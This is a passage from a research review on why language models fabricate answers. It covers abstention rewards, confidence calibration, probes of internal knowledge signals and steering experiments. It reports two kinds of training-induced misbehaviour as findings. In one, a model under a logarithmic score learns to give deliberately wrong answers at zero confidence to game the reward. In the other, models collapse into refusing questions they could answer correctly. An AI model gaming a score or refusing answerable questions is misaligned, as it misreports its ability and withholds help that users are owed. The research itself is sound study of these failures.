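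This is the strongest evidence so far for the incentive account, because the models, questions and algorithm were the same and only the reward for abstaining differed. The team also trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. In a test where it could consult documents, it abstained on 15, 24 and 34 percent of questions respectively, and its wrong answers fell from 27 to 19 to 16 percent. Che and colleagues cite Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) for a similar loss of abstention, called "refusal erosion", in which reinforcement learning reduces a model's tendency to decline to answer.

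The results also count against the no-signal version of the monitoring account. If Llama had withheld answers at random, about 37 percent of the answers it still gave would have been right. The actual figure was 60 percent, so the model must have withheld mainly wrong answers.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ternary-trained Llama declined only 2.7 percent of problems and solved 84.6 percent, so it had not merely learned to refuse unfamiliar kinds of question. A copy that had learned to abstain by imitating examples of "I don't know" declined 91.3 percent.

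Llama seems to have had some of the information it needed before this training. The original model made fewer errors and abstained more often when Wei and colleagues sampled several responses and took the most common one. Training for accuracy alone removed most of this benefit. The ternary reward may therefore have taught Llama to use an existing signal, although this comparison can't rule out that it also improved the signal.

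### When models learn to refuse too much

Rewarding abstention over errors can also lead a model to abstain on every question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models with the same ternary reward on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, and found that they could fall into this "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain errors and abstentions but no correct answer, and in every such group training favours abstention. If the model eventually abstains on every attempt, the rewards within each group are identical, so the advantages are all zero and learning stops. In one setting, Llama quickly reached 100 percent abstention.

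In the main comparison, Qwen abstained on 83.0 percent of Natural Questions after ternary training. It answered 11.9 percent correctly, down from 23.0 percent, and 5.1 percent wrongly. Some of what looks like excessive caution may be a sensible response to the penalty for errors, because the ternary reward gives abstaining a higher expected score than any answer with less than an even chance of being right, and Qwen had only such answers to most of these questions. Under that reward, it scores 6.8 points per 100 questions (11.9 − 5.1). The improved method of Gao and colleagues got 26.3 percent right and 24.2 percent wrong, which scores only 2.1. With Llama, however, the improved method scored higher even under the ternary reward, by 26.0 to 23.4.

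The method adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how the model does on each question. If any response in the group for that question is correct, an abstention is penalized as much as an error. If none is correct, an abstention receives a full point. The initial stage of training uses a binary reward for half the questions and this new reward for the rest, to keep the model answering.

When Gao and colleagues used the binary reward for every question in the first stage, abstention fell to zero. The second stage could not restore it because the model never abstained, so there were no abstentions to reinforce. This suggests that changing the reward may do little for a model that almost never says "I don't know", like the base models that Chen and colleagues tested. Such a model may first need examples or instructions that make it abstain sometimes.

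Che and colleagues found a more serious problem, in which a model stops answering questions that it can easily solve. Their analysis treats the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. Let *a* be the probability of answering a question and *v* the same tendency expressed as log-odds, which is the quantity that training adjusts. The usual method also includes an anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The combined push on *v* is:

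push on *v* = *a*(1 − *a*) × [*s* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

Here *s* is the expected score for answering, *v*₀ is the value of *v* in the original model, and β is the strength of the anchor. For a question the model usually gets right, *s* is positive and favours answering. If *v* has fallen below *v*₀, the anchor also favours answering. But *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both, so neither can do much to restore answering once the model has almost stopped. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts.

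The model can reach this state because it doesn't learn about each question separately. Errors on hard questions lower a general tendency to answer, and this affects easy questions too. Che and colleagues prove that the collapse requires three conditions:

- answering every question loses points on average;
- the questions share a limited internal measure of confidence;
- abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

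The researchers tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a mix of easy and hard questions. They measured the effect on 500 separate questions that the model answered well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer anyway, it was right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result.

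A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but resumed answering after more than 6,000 steps, although the team ran this test only once. The researchers designed the experiments to make collapse likely. They chose questions on which always answering would lose points, and they required each response to begin with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing. They did not test refusals in ordinary language.

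A model can therefore refuse a question it could answer correctly, because the penalty has made its decision to answer independent of the information it has learned. Someone who saw only the refusals might wrongly conclude that the penalty had trained the model to detect when it lacks an answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5 and an abstention earns nothing. The model should then answer only if it is more than 82 percent sure. But when the model rarely answers, groups with one answer and one abstention become common. In such a group, a correct answer gives rewards of 1 and 0, so its advantage is +1. A wrong answer gives rewards of −4.5 and 0, so its advantage is −1. Because the division gives both outcomes equal weight, training favours answering whenever the model is more than 50 percent sure, instead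 of the intended 82 percent.

Che and colleagues point out that the experiments of Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, for which 0.5 is the intended threshold anyway. The threshold is also 0.5 in *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts the advantage of abstaining according to how many of the attempted answers in a group are right, raising it when most are wrong and lowering it when most are right. *TIAR* scored higher than the ordinary ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, only slightly more than half, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once.

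### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Another solution is to have the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. Someone else can then decide which answers to use. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give one point for a correct answer and subtract a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A correct answer at full confidence scores 1, while a wrong answer scores −1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence.

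This reward, unlike the binary one, favors a model that distinguishes good guesses from bad ones. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of *p*, which yields *p*². The expected reward therefore rises both when the model is right more often and when it states its confidence more accurately.

Damani and colleagues also tried a logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error. With natural logarithms, a model that gave 10 percent confidence to an answer with a 10 percent chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.23. It could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. In a simple test task, a model trained with the logarithmic score learned to do this on nearly every question, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.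 With the Brier score, the model got 34.4 percent right and was still well calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score avoids the problem because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward to remedy collapse. The model always reports its confidence and has no option to withhold an answer during training. Users withhold low-confidence answers only afterward. Che and colleagues also argue that a correct answer should be worth more than one point. With no points for being correct, a model could improve its score on hard questions by making its answers worse and accurately reporting low confidence. With exactly one point, as in the reward of Damani and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no incentive to make a small improvement, because *p*² is flat at zero.

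The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on the same mixture of questions that had made it stop answering. This time, the share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. For the larger model, that share ended at 98 percent and accuracy at 94 percent.

However, a probe read this confidence from the model's internal activations, and the model did not state it in words. So the experiment is better evidence that training can improve a model's internal information than that the model will share it with users. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same Brier penalty but trains on confidence that the model states in words, both while reasoning and with its final answer.

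### Training for stated confidence targets

A fixed penalty teaches a model one level of caution, but a trivia game and a medical question call for different levels. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed; their model abstained at the same rate whatever the target.

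He and colleagues reproduced this failure and traced it to the same division by the standard deviation. A target of 10 percent implies a penalty of about 0.11 for an error, and a target of 90 percent implies a penalty of 9. But in a group with one error and one abstention, the division removes this difference in penalty size, and the error has an advantage of −1 under both targets.

They therefore subtract the group average but do not divide. Errors at high targets then produce very large changes, which can make training unstable. To limit these changes, the method gradually scales down all rewards at high targets during training. The rewards for correct answers and for errors shrink by the same factor, so the best decision for each question stays the same.

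The new method worked on average. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68 to 81 percent. On difficult mathematics problems, it responded even to one-percentage-point differences in the target, and higher targets removed wrong answers much faster than correct ones.

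The new model did much worse on obscure facts. Across targets from zero to 90 percent, its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a version of the SimpleQA test, fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points. This implies that only about 8 percent of the answers it chose to give were right. A model trained with a binary reward fell short by 39 points. The new model's average shortfall was 1 point on HotpotQA, one of the two question sets in its training data, and zero on GSM8K.

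He and colleagues suggest that SimpleQA offers less room for improvement because errors there more often reflect missing knowledge. But a model that could detect missing knowledge should do well on this test, since it could decline almost every question when the target was high. This model had learned to lower its risk when asked, yet it still answered many questions whose answers it didn't know. A low response criterion can't easily explain this, because the same model became much more selective on other questions. More likely, its confidence signal was poor for obscure facts, as expected under the monitoring account.

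### Whether the reward trained the monitor

The monitoring account can also explain why fabrication falls when the reward changes. Training might raise the confidence the model needs before it answers, connect an existing signal of ignorance to the decision to answer, or improve that signal. The account is compatible with all three, and the last two would repair the faults it describes.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* shows that training can improve how well a model reports its own knowledge. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked small models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. They gave one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate report, so a model that got the question wrong still earned a point for reporting that it didn't know the answer.

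The researchers created many slightly altered copies of each model, scored them all, and moved the original towards the higher-scoring ones. They measured discrimination with d′ (d-prime), which is zero when a model answers "yes" equally often for questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong. The smallest Qwen model's d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy on the trivia questions stayed at about 42 percent, so its reports became far more informative without any gain in knowledge. The AUROC of the three Qwen models, calculated from the probabilities behind their answers, reached about 0.75, up from 0.60 for one of them.

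The improvement carried over to a prompt the researchers never used in training, which told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the decision to answer or abstain matched whether the model knew the answer on 78 percent of questions, up from 60 percent.

A model might also do well on self-reports by noticing whether a question mentions familiar names. To test for this, Park and colleagues first taught the smallest Qwen model answers about fictional events, so that names seen in pretraining could not help. They then trained its self-reports using only ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy barely changed. The self-report training did not include these events, so it probably taught the model something general about recognising which questions it could answer.

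Training may have created a better signal, or it may only have connected the model's reports to an existing one. The tenth of the model's parameters that changed most accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in d′, which is consistent with either a new connection or a compact new signal.

The results of Wei and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. Ternary training made Llama much more accurate when it didn't abstain, but the answers alone can't show whether its internal signal improved. Researchers could test this by running the same probe before and after the reward changed and comparing its AUROC, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A higher AUROC after training would mean the reward had improved the signal itself. If the AUROC stayed the same, training had changed only how the model used the signal.

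## Measurements of what models register about their own knowledge

Researchers have several ways to measure a model's internal signal of what it knows. In the version of the monitoring account where models have no such signal, all of these methods should give an AUROC near 0.5, the level expected by chance.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest measure is the probability the model gives its answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers get lower probabilities, so researchers often take an average per token instead. Even then, a low probability may only mean that the same fact can be worded in many ways.

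In self-evaluation, researchers show a model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability the model assigns to the word "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) used this method and also found that models could largely predict whether they knew an answer.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues made it well known with a paper in *Nature* in 2024. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps:

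1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks each token.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second model usually judges this.
3. Work out the share *p* of the answers in each group, and add up −*p* ln *p* over the groups.

Suppose a model gives five answers about Kalai's birthday: "3 July", "July 3rd", "It's 3 July", "15 June" and "1 January". The first three mean the same thing, so the answers form three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. It would be zero if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if they all differed. The three answers DeepSeek-V3 actually gave were all different, so their entropy was the highest possible for three attempts.

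Probes need access to the model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations from one layer at one token, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a simple classifier to predict the labels and test it on new questions. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, searched for the best place to read correctness and found the signal mainly in the answer tokens. In clinical terms, this signal is closer to a feeling of rightness about a retrieved memory than to a feeling of knowing before the search.

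*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task in the 2024 *Nature* paper. Results were similar in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), where semantic entropy scored 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B on trivia, 0.74 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on medical ones. For Qwen3 4B, it scored 0.84, 0.72 and 0.65 on the same sets. Two probes on the Llama model did worse than semantic entropy on every set, with scores between 0.63 and 0.81.

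Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often this happens on seven datasets. Of the questions that produced hallucinations, between 39 percent (on ambiguous trivia questions) and 99 percent (on financial summaries) had sampled answers that all meant the same thing. On six of the seven datasets, token probabilities still tended to indicate less certainty for these hallucinations than for correct answers. But on most datasets, a sizeable minority of these hallucinations looked more certain than the typical correct answer, and on one dataset more than half did.

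### Unfamiliar names and wrong answers

A signal that a name is unfamiliar to the model is easy to confuse with a signal that its answer is wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives two examples. A model asked where Brenda Johnston was born may answer Portland because it has learned nothing about her. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer Chicago because the two names often appear together. A signal of unfamiliarity could detect only the first error.

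*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both signals in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions were about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, along with similar sets of writers, musicians and cities. A probe read the activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. It separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model. It separated famous athletes from obscure ones just as well, and all of those names are real, so odd-looking invented names can't explain the result.

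Yet the models often got the famous athletes wrong. Under strict grading, the smallest model answered correctly for none of the 42 and the largest for 19. Under more lenient grading, the numbers were 6 and 33. Small models typically identified the athlete and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

Probes were much worse at separating right from wrong answers about these famous athletes. The best clear result was an AUROC of 0.93 for the largest model, based on 9 athletes it got wrong and 33 it got right. For the smallest model, the most evenly balanced comparison gave only 0.58. Even 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because Brzezinka tried every layer and reported the best. With shuffled labels in the familiarity test, the same search still reached up to about 0.74, and the correctness test had half as many examples,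 which leaves more room for chance. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but that figure covers all the athletes, including the invented ones, so unfamiliar names probably account for some of it.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that in models adapted to Polish, the familiarity signal rises gradually with how well known a name is, and correct answers become more common as it rises. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports a more specific signal, present before the model answers, that indicates whether it can recall a particular fact about someone. This signal would be more useful for deciding whether to answer, since a model may know a scientist's field but not her birthday.

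*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* measured how much it matters where an error comes from. The researchers blocked the model's attention to the name in the question and checked how far its predicted answer shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association with the name. These are the AUROCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers:

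| Signal | Errors with no strong association | Errors from a misleading association |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B, probe on the last token | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, answer probability | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The method somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because it identifies the associated errors by a feature they share with correct answers. But the gap is wide. On a mixture of both kinds of error, detection for Llama had an AUROC of about 0.8, which suggests that an ordinary AUROC of that size may combine errors that are easy to detect with errors that are almost undetectable.

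Misleading associations accounted for almost 30 percent of Llama's errors about the most popular subjects but only about 1 percent of its errors about the least popular. After being trained to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, Llama refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind. The same training on associated errors led it to refuse only 33 percent. Rewarding a model for abstaining may therefore do little to prevent errors when its internal activity resembles that for a correct answer.

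### The cost of imperfect discrimination

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that models can't remove their factual errors without also losing correct answers, because they can't tell the two apart well enough. In their view, models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at recognising where their knowledge ends. Their review of published results found AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. GPT-4 reached 0.79 at best on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

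They used a simulation to estimate how many correct answers a model must discard to reduce its errors when its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.71. Each of 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, got a score from one of two overlapping curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. They then adjusted the scores to make them almost perfectly calibrated. To cut errors from 25 to 5 percent, the simulated model had to discard 52 percent of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28 percent, and the loss would fall below 5 percent only at 0.95 or more.

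For 100 questions, the figures work out like this:

| Policy | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Cut errors to 5, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| Cut errors to 5, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 |

The 5 percent is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. In the middle row, 5 of the 41 answers are wrong, or about 12 percent. Limiting errors to 5 percent of the answers given would require a far stricter threshold, which, on the simulation's curves, would discard about 97 percent of the correct answers.

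The simulation shows how much is lost at a given AUROC. The headline figure depends little on the exact curves, since two ordinary bell curves with an AUROC of 0.71 also give a loss of 52 percent. The simulation can't show that models are unable to improve on 0.71. Yona and colleagues call that a conjecture and support it with other evidence: probes for truth often fail on new kinds of data, models that learned to confess to breaking rules did not learn to confess to fabrications, and no model tested on SimpleQA Verified combined a high share of correct answers with a low share of errors.

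This evidence is suggestive but limited. Many of the AUROCs come from models that were small or already old by 2026. An AUROC also depends on the questions, and a test full of obscure names gives a higher score than one about celebrities. Training can raise it too. Park and colleagues trained small Qwen models to reach about 0.75.

If the conjecture is right, poor monitoring would be one reason developers reward guessing, and this link between the two accounts doesn't depend on badly designed benchmarks. A developer who penalised errors heavily would get a model that left most questions unanswered, including many it could answer. Developers are often unwilling to accept that, so they release models that guess.

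Yona and colleagues propose that models should give answers they are unsure of, but say that they are unsure. If a model is 60 percent sure of each of 100 answers, abstaining loses about 60 correct ones, while hedging keeps them. The wording only has to match how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. Current models do this badly, typically scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to this consistency and 1 means a perfect match. Even with a perfect match, a model that gives the same wrong date every time would still sound certain about it.

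### Knowledge that models encode but do not express

Other researchers think the information is in the model and that better probes will find it. The best-known source for this view is *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024). According to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper showed that information about truth is concentrated in particular tokens, and that a model may encode the correct answer even when it writes a wrong one.

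Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they collected many possible answers and paired every right answer with every wrong one. They defined a model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. By their definition, the model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations does better than any score based on its output probabilities.

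"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. A probe trained on the models' internal states to identify correct answers beat every score based on their outputs in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average the probe measured 40 percent more knowledge, with a difference of 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. The best output score always came from asking the model whether an answer was correct, so models can often recognise a correct answer that they are unlikely to write.

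One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The probe gave 0.47 to "Volvo Buses", 0.08 to "Volvo" and 0.02 to "BMW". The error resembles one a person makes when searching memory with a poor cue. "B58" brought back the wrong company, and Gemma didn't reject it, although its activations contained enough information to rule it out.

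In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe can't have done this just by favouring likely answers, because these answers were very unlikely. Its training would have encouraged it to favour likely answers, since the correct examples were the model's own first choices. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the correct answer to the samples by hand wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0 percent.

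This is good evidence that models store more than they express. It doesn't refute Yona and colleagues, because ranking the answers to one question is a different task from deciding which questions to answer. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but a system that required a score of at least 0.5 would have withheld it. To decide when to abstain, a model needs scores that are comparable across questions. Yona and colleagues doubt that any single internal representation of truth covers all obscure facts, and Brzezinka notes that even Orgad and colleagues' probes failed to generalise across datasets.

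### Errors made with confidence

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) reported such errors across several models and datasets in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied them more systematically in *HACK*. They asked three models each question six times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time, about two thirds of one trivia set and one third of a harder one. They then asked these questions again with different instructions.

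The models now got between 4 and 14 percent of them wrong. Some of the new instructions were designed to encourage carelessness, but errors appeared even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Llama had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". The models made many of these errors with high certainty, and methods that reduced hallucinations well on average did disproportionately badly on such errors.

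In these errors, models had the fact available but were certain of a wrong answer, as in the false-signal version of the monitoring account. The errors don't fit the simpler explanation that models fabricate because they lack a fact and fail to notice. A probe could still pick out many of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer. When Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on errors from one kind of instruction, its performance on another kind fell by less than 5 percent. So a model's output can express misplaced certainty while its activations contain a better signal.

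### The claim that models have no metacognition

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that models "lack metacognition entirely" and have no internal monitor of uncertainty or likely error. In their view, a model that outputs "I'm not sure" is producing a common phrase, not reporting an internal state. They also claim that nothing inside the model distinguishes true continuations from false ones.

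This claim is wrong about what information models contain. If nothing separated the cases, AUROC could not reach 0.99 for unfamiliar names and around 0.8 for wrong answers. The claim is closest to true for errors based on misleading associations, where answer probability did no better than chance and even the best probe reached only 0.69.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that information isn't a monitor unless the model uses it. This is a better argument, but the word "entirely" is still too strong. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues and by Cacioli, some models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. They could hardly have done so without some information about how likely they were to be right.

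The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* by Liu and colleagues describes models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones as generally weak to moderate. It cites studies in which GPT models largely failed to predict what they would later remember, and others in which commercial models judged their own predictions better than people did, though often with fewer than 50 examples. It also found that models often contain information about their likely success that doesn't change what they do.

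### What probes cannot show

Some probe results are implausibly high. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes scored at least 0.997 on one widely used set of questions, while no method based on repeated samples scored above 0.55 on any set. One possible reason is that many benchmarks supply right and wrong answers instead of having the model write its own. A probe can then learn to recognise how the wrong answers were written, and the labels have little to do with the model's own uncertainty.

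*PARALLAX* (2026) found that this practice inflated AUROCs by up to 0.43 on four of six common datasets. Controlling for it reduced most detectors to near chance. Two probes still reached 0.91 on one dataset, so the signal is sometimes real. On a harder dataset, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

Even when a model's activations predict its mistakes, they may reflect how hard the questions are rather than what that model knows. Ashuach and colleagues tested for this by predicting one model's mistakes from another model's activations at the end of the question, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. On factual questions, another model's activations did about as well as the model's own in two of the three cases, and in mathematics they did so in all three. The factual result may be partly because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of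 those questions.

The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted whether it was right better than the other model's did in all nine comparisons, by about 5 percent. They had no advantage in mathematics. So models seem to have some private information about what they can recall, but much of what a probe detects may be how hard the question is for any model. The researchers probed only the question, and might have found a larger advantage by probing the answer, where Liu, Tang and Tung found the strongest signal.

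Even private information may have no effect on the answer. Researchers train a probe with labels that the model doesn't have, and the probe may combine activations in a way that no later part of the model does. For example, Brzezinka checked 2,520 of the Polish models' answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. The smallest model never refused, although a probe of its activations distinguished famous names from the others almost perfectly.

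This looks like the unused-signal version of the monitoring account, but a response criterion near zero would also explain it, and the instruction to reply in one sentence may have discouraged refusals. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

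## Experiments that alter the internal signals

Researchers alter a model's activations to test whether it uses a signal, which probes can't show. If altering one signal makes the model start or stop declining to answer, and random alterations of the same size don't, the signal can influence whether the model answers.

### Steering and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. To steer a model, researchers choose a direction *d* and a strength α, then replace the activation *x* with *x* + α*d* while the model runs. They can also remove a direction, so that no part of the model can move the activation along it.

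The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for two sets of prompts, such as questions about real and invented people, and subtract one average from the other. The result mixes everything that differs between the two sets. To separate these differences, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. They label a feature by looking at which texts activate it. Each feature has its own direction, so they can also use it to steer the model.

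A large enough change to a model's internal activations in almost any direction will alter what it writes, so effects from small changes are more convincing. Removing a signal can be more informative than adding to it, because removal shows whether the model normally relies on the signal.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched for features that were active on the names of known items but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

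The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on unknown names, including "Michael Joordan" and a supposed Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while its counterpart was active on known names, including Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

The team steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss.

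These steering vectors were large, about twice the normal size of the activations. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights gives better evidence. Refusals became much rarer, so the model normally relies on that direction to refuse. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. That would fit the results of Chen and colleagues on base models. The signal would already exist after pretraining, and later training would connect it to the words "I don't know".

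Strengthening the unknown-name feature also made some of the model's later attention heads attend less to the name in the question, even when the name was known. These heads normally extract facts from the name, so the model may decline because it can no longer retrieve the fact, not because it has checked and found nothing. In Nelson and Narens's account of human memory, a quick feeling of not knowing similarly prevents a search from starting.

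### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced part of the model with a more interpretable network of 30 million features and mapped which features activated or inhibited others on a given prompt. Because each map describes the replacement network, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by altering features in the original model.

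They asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised that it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The maps suggest the following steps:

1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
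3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. For Batkin, they are weaker than the features that favour an apology.
4. Jordan's name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features. The model then gives the answer.

When the team strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened these features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

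Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the team generally needed changes much larger than the features' ordinary activity to get an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The study is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it can't show what share of Haiku's refusals or fabrications the mechanism explains.

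### When a familiar name suppresses the refusal

The team also asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When the team asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku declined.

Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the refusal. Haiku declined to answer once the team had weakened them substantially. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson, and activating them made Haiku fabricate an answer.

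This is the clearest causal support for the false-signal version of the monitoring account. Haiku had a working mechanism for declining to answer, and used it when asked about Batson. The mechanism failed for Karpathy because the signal responded to his familiar name, even though the model lacked the fact in question.

Haiku's features respond to the name in the question before the model has written any title. This makes them closer to a feeling of knowing, such as being sure you know Australia's capital before you recall it, than to a feeling of rightness, which concerns a memory that has already come back. The misfire does resemble a false feeling of rightness in one way, since both are fast signals that let a wrong answer through. A check on the retrieved title could still have prevented the error. The published map contains no such check, though the method could easily have missed one.

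The wrong title also resembled a correct answer, because Karpathy is known for work on deep learning. Healthy people make a similar error when they accept that Moses took the animals onto the Ark. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in Gemma 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It links false answers to strong misleading associations and weak evaluation, not to missing facts.

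### Where the default comes from

If post-training rewards guessing, as the incentive account holds, a default refusal is surprising in a finished assistant. Lindsey and colleagues think that pretraining encourages guessing and that fine-tuning taught Haiku to avoid it. When they gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". However, that completion and the refusal both came from the same finished model. The team did not trace the mechanism before and after fine-tuning, so its origin is a reasonable inference that they did not test directly.

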